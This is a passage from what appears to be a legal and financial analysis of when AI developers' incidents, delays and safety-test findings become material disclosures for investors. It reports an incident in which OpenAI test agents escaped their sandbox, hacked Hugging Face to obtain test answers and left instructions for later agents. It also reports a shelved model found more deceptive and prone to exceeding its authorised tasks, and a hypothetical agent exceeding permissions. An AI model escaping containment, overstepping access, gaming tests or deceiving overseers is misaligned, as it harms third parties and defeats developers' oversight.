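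An earlier Gemini failure was more serious for investors. In February 2024 Gemini's image generator drew historical figures inaccurately, including Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the following Monday. The fall does not prove the incident was material, but Google had withdrawn a feature of an important new product, and its own instructions to the model had partly caused the fault.

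The threatening reply could also have become material if Google had known of a worse problem. For example, if Google had found thousands of similar threats in its logs, and the only fix was to remove Gemini from its search engine, investors would have had good reason to care about the cause, even though the published exchange would have been the same.

### When a claim about safety is more than puffery

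After an incident, plaintiffs search the company's old statements for promises it broke. Many of these are puffery, as CVS's commitment to "responsible AI" was. Cigna, a health insurer, told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. Regulators later found serious violations and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Cigna's statements were also puffery, too generic to assure investors that the company was actually complying.

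Context can make a slogan grounds for a shareholder lawsuit. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims that it put safety first. Massey had supported those claims with injury rates it presented as better than the industry average, and the plaintiffs alleged the rates were false. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, which later settled for $265 million. Investors could check an injury rate, and they had reason to care about it after earlier deaths at Massey's mines.

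A committee can test a safety claim by asking what evidence would prove it false.

| Statement by an AI company | Likely treatment after an incident |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Puffery, because no test could disprove it |
| "We continue to improve our safeguards" | Usually too vague, but misleading if the company had just cut them |
| "A person reviews every report of sexualised images of children" | A factual claim, false if the company reviewed only some of them |
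| "Our filter blocks 99% of requests to undress real people" | A factual claim, but one harmful image does not disprove it |

The last example shows why an incident does not automatically make a claim false. If users make 10 million such requests, a filter that works exactly as described will still let 100,000 through. The plaintiff needs evidence that the company gave a figure that was wrong at the time, or that the company left out something important, such as having tested the filter only in English.

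SpaceX's prospectus contains both puffery and checkable claims. SpaceX wrote that it believed Grok could deliver "the most objective and relevant insights", which is mostly puffery. The words "we believe" give some further protection, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. SpaceX also stated that its safeguards included automated detection tools, filters and human review. A plaintiff could disprove that by showing that one of these safeguards did not exist. Further abusive images would not disprove it, because SpaceX said only that such measures "help" reduce safety problems.

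xAI had made a bolder claim in January 2026. It said that it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, and that it stopped users from generating them where they were illegal. Satter and colleagues report that Grok was still producing sexualised images in February, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, and that NBC News found more in April. These findings do not settle whether the claim was false, because they do not show that users made the images in places where they were illegal. xAI was also a private company when it made the claim, so investors might struggle to connect it with a purchase of shares. If SpaceX repeated it to shareholders today while its own tests showed the block failing, they would have a much stronger case.

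A narrow denial needs the same care. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement covered only his own knowledge and only nudity, while many of the complaints concerned minors in underwear or bikinis. Such a denial can be accurate but still be a half-truth if the speaker has reports of closely related abuse. The account by Satter and colleagues does not show that Musk had any. Before an executive of a listed company makes a similar denial, the disclosure committee should ask the safety team for its unpublished reports, including those that fall just outside the denial's wording.

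## Judging model regressions, weak training results and delays

An offensive chatbot reply usually reduces revenue only if regulators, advertisers or customers react to it. Releasing a model late, or releasing one that works less well than its predecessor, can reduce sales immediately because customers can switch to a rival's model, so materiality is often easier to show. Plaintiffs have more trouble proving that executives' optimistic statements were false when made, and a federal statute protects many predictions that turn out to be wrong.

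### The suit over Gemini 3.5 Pro

On 2 October 2026 a shareholder, Chris Stewart, sued Alphabet, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, in the federal court for Northern California. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026) quotes the complaint, which challenges Pichai's remarks about the model. At Google's developer conference on 19 May, Pichai said, "Give us until next month to get it to you", and described the model as "showing great improvements". On a special investor call on 3 June, he said, "we expect Gemini 3.5 Pro will be coming in June". Stewart alleges that Alphabet hid "disappointing training results" and the long delay they would cause.

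Google had not launched Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of June. At about 2 p.m. in New York on 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the company was months behind schedule. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) reports that Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its abilities, particularly in coding, but the results fell short. Alphabet's Class A shares closed 4.4% lower on 16 July, at $354.46 (Levine, *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*, 2026). Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so the fall was worth roughly $200 billion. That figure does not measure the effect of the delay alone, because Bloomberg also reported that Google staff were worried about better models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

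The case is at an early stage. Investors had until 1 December to apply to lead the class, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *GOOGL/GOOG Shareholder Alert* (2026). The court will appoint a lead plaintiff, who would usually file a fuller complaint. Alphabet will then probably ask the judge to dismiss it.

### Whether the delay was material

Stewart can point out that Gemini 3.5 Pro was to be Google's most powerful model and that Pichai named a specific month. Pichai also repeated the date on a call for investors, which suggests that Alphabet expected them to care about it.

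The reason for the delay matters too. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6 late because the US government raised security concerns, and Anthropic had disabled its two most advanced models for part of June because of a government order. Those interruptions may have reduced sales, but investors could learn little from them about how good the models were. A failed attempt to improve Gemini's coding suggests that Google was struggling to catch up with its rivals.

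Alphabet can answer that a few months' delay to one product is small for a company that earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024. If the model would hypothetically have added $500 million a month to profit, a three-month delay would cost $1.5 billion, or 1.25% of that income. Customers could already use Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from the same family. Investors also know that training a frontier model is uncertain and launch dates slip.

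The argument from size is the weaker one. Much of Alphabet's market value depends on whether it can compete in AI, so *Litwin* would probably help Stewart even if the lost revenue was small. A two-week delay would probably have been immaterial, but a delay of several months, caused by poor results in one of the most competitive uses of AI, was probably material once Google knew about it.

The complaint does not establish when that was. As Bot Mutiny points out, the only training setback the complaint cites came in late June, after both of Pichai's statements. If training was going well on 3 June, the prediction was honest when Pichai made it. Stewart could argue that Alphabet should have withdrawn the date after the late-June results, but courts disagree about whether companies have a duty to update.

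The proposed class also includes people who bought between 1 and 16 July, when anyone could see that Google had missed its June date. They can complain only that Alphabet hid the cause and likely length of the delay. Alphabet would argue that its silence on both points was a pure omission.

Later events partly support each side. On 30 September, Levine writes, Reuters reported that Google no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, which suggests that its problems were serious. On the same day, Google announced a limited release of a successor, Gemini 4 Argon, so the lasting damage may have been modest. Neither event shows what Pichai knew in May.

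Investors have also sued over securities that Alphabet sold in June 2026, alleging that the offering documents described existing problems as mere risks. EconoTimes' *Rosen Law Firm Announces Alphabet Class Action Over June 2026 Offerings* (2026) does not link that suit to Gemini 3.5 Pro. For claims under Section 11, those investors would not have to prove what executives knew.

### The safe harbour for predictions

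Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, so that companies could publish forecasts without being sued each time one proved wrong. It covers forecasts of revenue and income, plans for future products, and the assumptions behind them. A company sued by investors over such a statement escapes liability if any one of these is true:

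1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result materially different.
2. The statement was immaterial.
3. The plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

If an executive makes the prediction aloud, the warning can be short. The executive must say that the statement is forward-looking and that actual results could differ materially, and must refer listeners to an easily available document with the full warnings. Investor calls usually open with this short warning, but a speech to software developers may not. A prediction made without any warning still has the third protection, which means that recklessness is not enough for liability, as it can be for an ordinary false statement.

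The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *In re Cutera* (2010) that each of these protections is enough on its own. If a prediction carries adequate warnings, the speaker's knowledge is irrelevant. Stewart's fallback argument is that Pichai knew the June date was false. For any statement the safe harbour covers, that argument will help only if Alphabet's warnings were missing or inadequate.

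The safe harbour does not apply to SEC enforcement, to companies that do not yet file periodic reports, or to statements made in connection with an IPO. It would therefore not cover a prediction in Anthropic's prospectus about future models, although a similar doctrine developed by the courts, called "bespeaks caution", may help.

### What makes a warning meaningful

A meaningful warning lists the specific things that could make the prediction fail. "AI development is uncertain" could appear in any developer's filings and gives investors no information about a particular launch. Suppose the example company predicts a June launch for a model that has not finished training. It could warn that the model must still reach a set score on coding tests, that the model missed this score in April, and that another failure would mean about three months of retraining.

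The company also has to update the warning as the facts change. If the model fails again on 20 May and an executive repeats the June date on 3 June, a warning written in April no longer describes the risk accurately. The company cannot leave out an important known cause of failure, but it does not have to predict the exact cause of a later failure.

### Why statements about present progress fall outside

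Uncertainty is a reason to protect predictions, but not statements about the present, which a company can check before it speaks. Executives often combine the two in the same sentence, which makes the distinction difficult to apply.

In the Ninth Circuit, investors must point to a concrete claim about a present or past fact to avoid the safe harbour. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), executives of a medical-software company forecast growth and described the current state of their sales pipeline, the deals they hoped to close. The court held that the safe harbour did not cover the description of the pipeline, and that warnings about the forecast could not make up for a false account of the facts supporting it. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the court protected Tesla's statement that it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, because any announced goal implies that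 the company thinks it can reach it.

The same distinction would apply to a developer's statements about an unfinished model:

| Statement | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "We plan to release the model in June" | A prediction, so the safe harbour can apply |
| "We are on track for June" | Usually a prediction too, after *Wochos* |
| "The model is making great progress" | A claim about the present, so outside the safe harbour, but probably puffery |
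| "The model has passed all our coding tests" | A fact, so outside the safe harbour and false if the model failed one |
| "The model has passed all our coding tests, so we will release it in June" | Only the June date can be protected, and a warning about the date does not excuse a false claim about the tests |

According to Levine, Stewart argues that Pichai's remarks described existing facts. That is hard to accept for "we expect Gemini 3.5 Pro will be coming in June", which is a prediction. The phrase "showing great improvements" over earlier versions does describe the present, but a judge may find it too vague to be false. Stewart would have a better claim if the amended complaint showed that the new model was scoring below the old one on 19 May.

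### Upstart's lending model

Such suits are becoming more common. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, count seven AI-related securities suits in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports eight in 2026 by early April.

The eighth was against Upstart Holdings, which uses AI to assess borrowers for banks and other lenders. In May 2025 it launched an updated system, Model 22, and told investors that the new model was more accurate and would increase loan approvals. Upstart raised its annual revenue forecast that month and again in August. On 4 November it reported quarterly revenue below its forecast and cut its annual forecast. It said Model 22 had "overreacted" to signals about the economy and approved too few loans. The shares fell about 10%.

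SueWallSt's *Claims Focus on Alleged Misrepresentations About AI Model Calibration* (2026), a notice from plaintiffs' lawyers, puts Upstart's shortfall at $3 million, about 1% of the roughly $280 million it had forecast. The news was probably still material because Upstart had missed its own forecast, its business depends on the model, and it expected the damage to continue into the next quarter. According to the notice, Upstart's conversion rate, roughly the share of loan enquiries that end in a loan, also fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. That drop of about 14% is a better sign than the $3 million of how badly the model was affecting sales.

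Upstart admitted that it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative about credit. This proves that managers chose caution, but not that they knew in August how far approvals would fall. Internal approval figures for July and August would be much stronger evidence of what they knew. The case also shows that whether a change counts as a regression depends on whose interests are considered. A model that rejects more borrowers may protect lenders from bad loans while reducing the revenue of the company that built it.

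Upstart faces an older suit in Ohio, in which investors alleged that it exaggerated its model's superiority and reliability as market conditions weakened. In September 2023 the judge dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor in Upstart, according to Willkie (2023), the law firm that represented Third Point. The judge let other claims continue, and in March 2025 allowed the case to proceed as a class action, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Claims about how well an AI model works can therefore survive a motion to dismiss, though these claims are still unproven.

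### Apple's delayed Siri features

In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use personal information and recognise what was on the user's screen. In March 2025 it postponed these features indefinitely. National Pension Service, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit by investors, alleges that Apple promised the features for the iPhone 16 launch in autumn 2024 while it "barely possessed a working prototype", according to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz. The fund also alleges that Apple's demonstration was a video mock-up of technology that did not exist.

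An earlier complaint in the case, published by the law firm BLB&G (2025), quotes less specific promises, such as "over the next year" and "in the coming months". Pichai's "June" is easier to attack than "the coming months", because a company can be very late before the vaguer phrase is clearly false. The alleged mock-up could be more dangerous for Apple than either phrase. If viewers reasonably understood the video to show working software, Apple was making a claim about the present, which the safe harbour does not protect.

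Apple responds that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the work would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). In February 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Both sides have finished their written arguments, but the judge does not appear to have ruled. There also appears to be no ruling on Upstart's Model 22.

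The Siri delay may have affected Apple more through lost iPhone sales than through its direct cost. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to iPhone buyers over the missing features, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). That is about 0.2% of Apple's annual pre-tax income, so the direct cost gives little sign that the delay was material. But Siri is part of the iPhone, Apple's largest source of revenue. The bank Morgan Stanley downgraded Apple's shares after the delay, citing a consumer survey that suggested fewer people would upgrade to the iPhone 16. If even 2% of iPhone buyers waited a year, Apple would lose about $4 billion of that year's sales, many times the settlement.

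### What earlier rulings suggest

The suits over Gemini, Model 22 and Siri are all in the federal court for Northern California, and recent decisions give the companies some arguments. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving technology. Pao and colleagues explain that Tesla had warned investors how complex and changeable the technology was, which made it harder to infer that its missed deadlines were fraudulent. In August 2025 a judge in Northern California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells AI tools for programmers. Three former employees had described gaps in performance, but none identified a feature that worked worse than GitLab claimed.

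Technical language in a company's statements can help investors who sue it. A Michigan judge dismissed investors' claims over statements that cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, were "fully driverless", but let them challenge statements that the cars had reached "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering standard. The judge could not decide without evidence whether the cars met that standard. An AI developer that publishes a benchmark score runs a similar risk, because investors can compare the score with the developer's internal results. This gives companies a reason to be vague, although an exact and accurate score would tell investors more.

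### When a deployed model quietly gets worse

A model already in use can deteriorate without anyone announcing it, whereas a delay eventually becomes obvious. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change later in the month made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

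Users complained before Anthropic understood the problem. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected different models at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

Anthropic was private at the time. If it had been listed, the faults would probably not have been material. Anthropic repaired them within weeks, and by its own figures its annualised revenue rose from over $5 billion in August to nearly $7 billion in October. Rapid growth can hide cancellations, so a disclosure committee should still have checked whether affected users were cancelling more often than others.

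Suppose the example company's coding assistant, which brings in $4 billion a year, has a similar fault. The resulting drop in quality could become a known trend under Item 303, a breach of a service promise, or neither.

| What the company finds | Trend or breach? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers were worse for six weeks, but customers renew at the usual rate | Neither | Repair costs |
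| After the repair, the renewal rate stays ten percentage points lower | Known trend | $400 million of yearly revenue, or up to 5% of pre-tax income |
| The assistant misses an accuracy level guaranteed to customers who pay $1.2 billion a year | Breach of a service promise | Between a small refund and the loss of those customers |

The trend that matters most to investors is in customers' behaviour rather than in the model's quality. Complaints on social media are weak evidence, because people complain about AI models constantly. A fall in use among large customers is better evidence, and it may appear months before their contracts are due for renewal. Once managers see this fall, repairing the model does not remove the need to disclose if customers are still leaving.

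Many service agreements guarantee only that a model will be available, for example 99.9% of the time. A model can meet that guarantee even if its answers are poor. If the example company has promised accuracy, the committee should check what the contract gives customers when the model falls short. A refund of 10% of two months' fees would cost $20 million, or 0.25% of annual pre-tax income. A right to cancel would put the full $1.2 billion in annual fees at risk, which is 3% of revenue and could be 15% of pre-tax income if costs stayed the same.

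Even a regression that is neither a trend nor a breach can make a later statement false. Suppose the company tells investors in May that its assistant solves 80% of a set of programming problems, and an update in July reduces the score to 65%. The May statement was true, but if an executive who knows about the July result repeats the figure in September, the September statement is false. It may also be material if customers choose between assistants largely on such scores.

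A company can also make a model worse on purpose by replacing it with a smaller version that costs less to run. Suppose this saves the example company $500 million a year, 6.25% of its pre-tax income, and executives tell investors that profits rose because of "more efficient engineering". Investors would want to know that the savings came from a weaker product, since customers may notice and leave. The explanation could be a half-truth of the kind alleged against CVS.

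In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The three faults did not contradict this, because they were accidents. A listed developer that made the same promise to investors would need to check it against every cost-saving change its engineers made.

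## Judging safety-evaluation findings and near-misses

A developer whose model gets worse in use eventually loses customers, but a bad test result or a near-miss may cost it nothing, because engineers may fix the fault before anyone is hurt. Courts have faced a similar problem with drug companies, which may hear of a possible side effect long before anyone can prove that their product caused it.

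### A cold remedy and the loss of smell

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc product that people applied inside the nose. It made up about 70% of the company's sales. According to the investors who sued, a doctor told Matrixx in 1999 that several patients had lost their sense of smell, possibly because of Zicam. In 2002 a researcher sent the company summaries of older studies on zinc and loss of smell. By September 2003 a colleague of the researcher had seen ten patients with the same possible reaction and planned to present the findings at a medical meeting. Matrixx warned him that he did not have permission to name its products, and he removed the name.

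In October, Matrixx forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, and in January 2004 it raised the figure to 80%. Its shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97 after a news agency reported that regulators were looking into complaints. Matrixx publicly denied any link. The shares recovered to $13.40, then fell to $9.94 in a day after a television programme reported the research, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*.

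The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that such reports cannot be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. Doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors may too. But the Court did not treat every report as material. Reichertz, in *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II*, quotes the justices' observation that US regulators logged nearly 500,000 reports of drug side effects in 2009, and that a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill anyway. Investors need "something more", which can come from the "source, content, and context" of the reports.

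The reports that the cold remedy Zicam could cause loss of smell came from medical experts and pointed to a plausible biological cause. They also threatened the company's main product, because few people would risk their sense of smell to treat a cold (Wisconsin Law Journal's *09-1156 Matrixx nitiatives, Inc., v. Siracusano* (2011)). A disclosure committee can likewise consider whether an AI test result comes from experts, has a plausible cause, and threatens the company's main product.

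| | Points towards materiality | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An experienced outside tester who can reproduce the fault | One anonymous user's screenshot |
| Content | Logs explain why the model misbehaves, and the harm could be large | Strange output with no known cause or consequence |
| Context | The model earns much of the company's revenue, and executives have praised its safety | The model is a research prototype that investors have never heard of |

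Suppose the example company's current coding agent exceeded its permissions in none of 400 test runs, and its new agent did so in three of 400. The difference is too small to be statistically significant. But if customers will run the new agent 2 million times a day, the same rate would produce 15,000 violations daily. If engineers can also see in the logs why the agent does it, the committee should not dismiss the three cases as chance.

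The Court did not create a general duty to publish such results. It said companies can control what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". Matrixx had said the safety of Zicam's key ingredient was well established, although it had done no studies to rule out the suspected link. The investors also relied on the company's revenue forecasts, which did not mention safety. A developer that forecasts strong sales of a model while hiding a serious fault in it could face the same claim.

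### When "we assess the risk as low" misleads

Developers often give their safety findings as opinions, such as "we assess the risk as low", because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster exactly. The rules for opinions come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that the manufacturers had paid Omnicare illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then sued under Section 11.

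Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable for an opinion in three situations:

1. The company does not believe it.
2. The opinion contains a false fact. "The risk is low because an outside laboratory tested the model" is an example if no laboratory did.
3. The company omits material facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

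On the third point, Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. But if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can leave out the doubt. Investors also have to read an opinion in light of the surrounding warnings and industry customs. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare's own statements were misleading.

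In the Second Circuit case *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the company had left out repeated criticism from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a much more serious omission than one junior lawyer's doubt. Genzyme, which Sanofi bought in 2011, was developing Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Since 2002 the FDA had criticised the design of the drug's trials because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Genzyme nevertheless put the chance of approval by March 2014 at 90%. Investors held securities that would pay $1 each if the drug was approved by then. In November 2013 the FDA published its reviewers' criticisms, and the securities lost 62% of their value. The FDA rejected the drug the next month, then approved it a year later without new final-stage trials.

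The judges ruled for Sanofi. The FDA had also said that it might accept the trials if the drug had an extremely large effect, and the effect was large, so Sanofi's optimism did not conflict with the FDA's criticism. The investors were sophisticated and knew that drug companies and the FDA argue about trial design. The court accepted that they would have been interested in the criticism, but a company does not have to disclose a fact merely because it weighs against a forecast. The decision was the Second Circuit's first on this part of *Omnicare*, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Omnicare* (2016).

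These rulings suggest how a court might treat a developer that wrote "we assess the risk as low":

| What the developer left out | Probably misleading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of its seven testers rated the risk as moderate | No | Investors do not expect everyone to agree |
| Most of its testers rated the risk as high | Yes | The opinion does not fairly match what the company knew |
| It had tested only an earlier version of the model | Yes, if the versions differ in ways that affect the risk | Investors would expect it to test the model it was describing |
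| A regulator disliked its test method but said very strong results might suffice, and the results were very strong | No | The facts resemble those in *Sanofi* |

Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the *Omnicare* opinion, objected that an expert who gives an opinion promises only as much investigation as the expert considers adequate. His objection is especially strong for AI, because experts have not settled how much testing is enough. Kagan answered that a company can disclose the basis for its opinion or make clear how tentative it is. For example, a developer could write that it tested the model for 300 hours, only in English, and found no serious fault.

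### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Safety testers try to make a model fail, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, so the number of failures they find depends partly on how hard they try. Reports of a drug's side effects, by contrast, come from patients who used it normally. A thousand failures in a month of expert attacks may therefore worry an investor less than one failure in ordinary use.

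A clean result can also be weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model passes 1,000 random test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 10 million uses a day, that would mean about 30,000 failures daily.

The other main difference is that a drug company needs the FDA's approval, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model, so a bad finding is less likely to stop the AI developer's sales. But its investors have no outside verdict and depend more on the developer's own opinion. They also have no equivalent of the decades of published FDA guidance that helped Sanofi, so a developer should not count on a court to assume that its investors knew how testing works.

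Governments sometimes intervene, as when US security concerns delayed GPT-5.6. A finding that is likely to lead to a similar government order resembles FDA criticism much more closely than other findings do.

Cars may be a better comparison than drugs. After *Matrixx*, WilmerHale asked whether carmakers would have to disclose a few reports of brake failure. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and, like AI developers, can often repair a fault after sale. A drug company can't remove a side effect from a molecule, so whether a fix exists matters more for cars and AI models than for drugs.

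### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

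Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and confined the agents to an isolated computing environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. This was strictly an AI incident because it harmed an outside company, though investors might care about it mainly as a near-miss, since agents with these abilities could have done much more damage.

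If both companies had been listed, the break-in would clearly have been a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents got in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Its announcement on 16 July was therefore quick. If Hugging Face's committee was still assessing the incident then, the company could have reported it under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K.

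OpenAI's position is less clear, because an agent's intrusion into another company is not usually a cybersecurity incident for the company that runs the agent. But a forum post, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, says the agents first hacked through OpenAI's network and left instructions in its software for later agents. If so, they endangered OpenAI's systems too, and Item 1.05 could apply.

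The five-day gap was probably not as bad as it looks. The same post says that OpenAI "supposedly" did not realise what had happened until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July, a weekend. If a listed developer had then decided on Monday, 20 July that the incident was material, its 8-K would have been due on Friday, 24 July. Even if it had decided on 16 July, it would have had until 22 July, a day after OpenAI spoke. A better question is why OpenAI had not noticed earlier, since the post says the agents began trying to escape on 9 July.

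A listed developer would have had to stop insiders from trading while it stayed silent. It could have told Hugging Face and the FBI before it told investors, because Regulation FD does not restrict what a company tells victims or the police. An executive who assured investors during those days that the company tested its models securely would have told them a serious half-truth.

Materiality is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and nobody was hurt. They list questions that OpenAI had not answered, including how hard the test environment was to escape and how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products. Engineers might repair a badly built environment in days, but if a well-built one failed, OpenAI might have to suspend such tests and delay its next model. The breach also suggested that OpenAI's models were unusually good at hacking,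 which some customers would pay for. Investors could therefore have considered the breach important even if they disagreed about whether it was bad news.

For a developer that earns most of its income from such models, the breach was probably material once the developer knew its agents were responsible. An unreleased flagship model had attacked another company, and the FBI was involved. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the breach "a significant security incident". The head of a listed company who had said that would struggle to argue the breach was unimportant.

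OpenAI later found that its agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). If a listed developer had told investors that only one company was affected, it would probably have had a duty to correct that statement. Arnold and Llerena conclude that state AI safety laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach at all.

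### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

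Here the finding changed a launch, so a committee can treat it partly as a delay and estimate the lost profit. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the example company had expected $150 million of profit a month from the shelved model and launched a replacement after six weeks, it would lose $225 million, or 2.8% of its annual pre-tax income. That loss is probably immaterial unless the company misses a forecast. If nobody knew how to correct the behaviour, the delay could last much longer and the finding would matter far more.

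A listed developer would first check what it had told investors. If it had announced an October launch, some courts might require it to update that date, and executives could not repeat the date once they knew the launch had been shelved. The developer's next quarterly report, due by 9 November for a large company whose quarter ended on 30 September, would have to discuss the shelved launch if a material effect on revenue was reasonably likely. Under federal law, the developer could probably wait until that report unless an earlier statement or a sale of shares created a duty to disclose sooner. Nasdaq's rule on prompt disclosure could still require it to announce a material delay before then.

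If OpenAI, which is private, had discussed an October release with prospective investors, it would have needed to tell them about the decision before they invested.

If a company has told investors that it does not release models that fail its safety tests, shelving a model that fails also keeps that claim true. Investors who learn of the delay may be disappointed about sales, but they also learn that the company follows its rule.

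### Anthropic's revised risk ratings

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised two ratings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One was its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

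The second change corrected a rating in Anthropic's February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in the February report. When it searched the exchanges, an AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

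If a listed developer had published the same ratings, the two changes would raise different legal questions. The misalignment rating was a new judgement, so the change does not show that the earlier opinion was misleading. The February rating rested on an incomplete investigation, and under *Omnicare* an investor could argue that the company should have checked that its filters were running before giving this opinion. If the company honestly did not know about the gap, that would probably defeat the claim under Rule 10b-5, but not under Section 11.

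Both claims would also require the difference between "very low" and "low" to be material, and these terms have no agreed numerical meaning. Suppose they meant a 0.1% and a 1% chance, respectively, of a $20 billion loss to the example company. The expected loss would rise from $20 million to $200 million, or from 0.25% to 2.5% of annual pre-tax income. Without any misuse, lost customers or regulatory action, the change was probably immaterial. Investors might learn more from Anthropic's admission that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely, because that affects how much they can trust its other ratings.

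If the rating had been material to a listed developer, the developer should have corrected it promptly. Anthropic was still private when it closed the gap in April and published the correction in August. By the time it publicly filed its registration statement in October, anyone could read about both changes.

Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, review the draft report against internal messages and documents. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Omitting a dispute among senior staff is harder to justify than omitting a junior lawyer's doubt. Anthropic published the review, so an investor would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the dispute. But Anthropic removed all details of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about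 alignment. If that incident seriously conflicted with the rating, publishing the criticism would not make up for leaving the incident out.

### A procedure for sorting findings

A large developer may produce thousands of test results a month, and its disclosure committee cannot discuss them all. The safety team can sort them by asking five questions:

1. **How severe could the harm be?** The team estimates the worst plausible cost to the company, including lawsuits and government action. If even that is trivial, it goes straight to question 5.
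2. **Is the model deployed?** A fault in a product on sale can already be hurting customers. A fault in an unreleased model usually matters less, unless staff use the model in ways that could harm outsiders.
3. **Does anyone know how to fix it?** The team should count a fault as fixed only after it has repeated the test.
4. **Will a release date or revenue change?** Finance staff put a figure on the delay, the lost sales or the cost of removing a feature.
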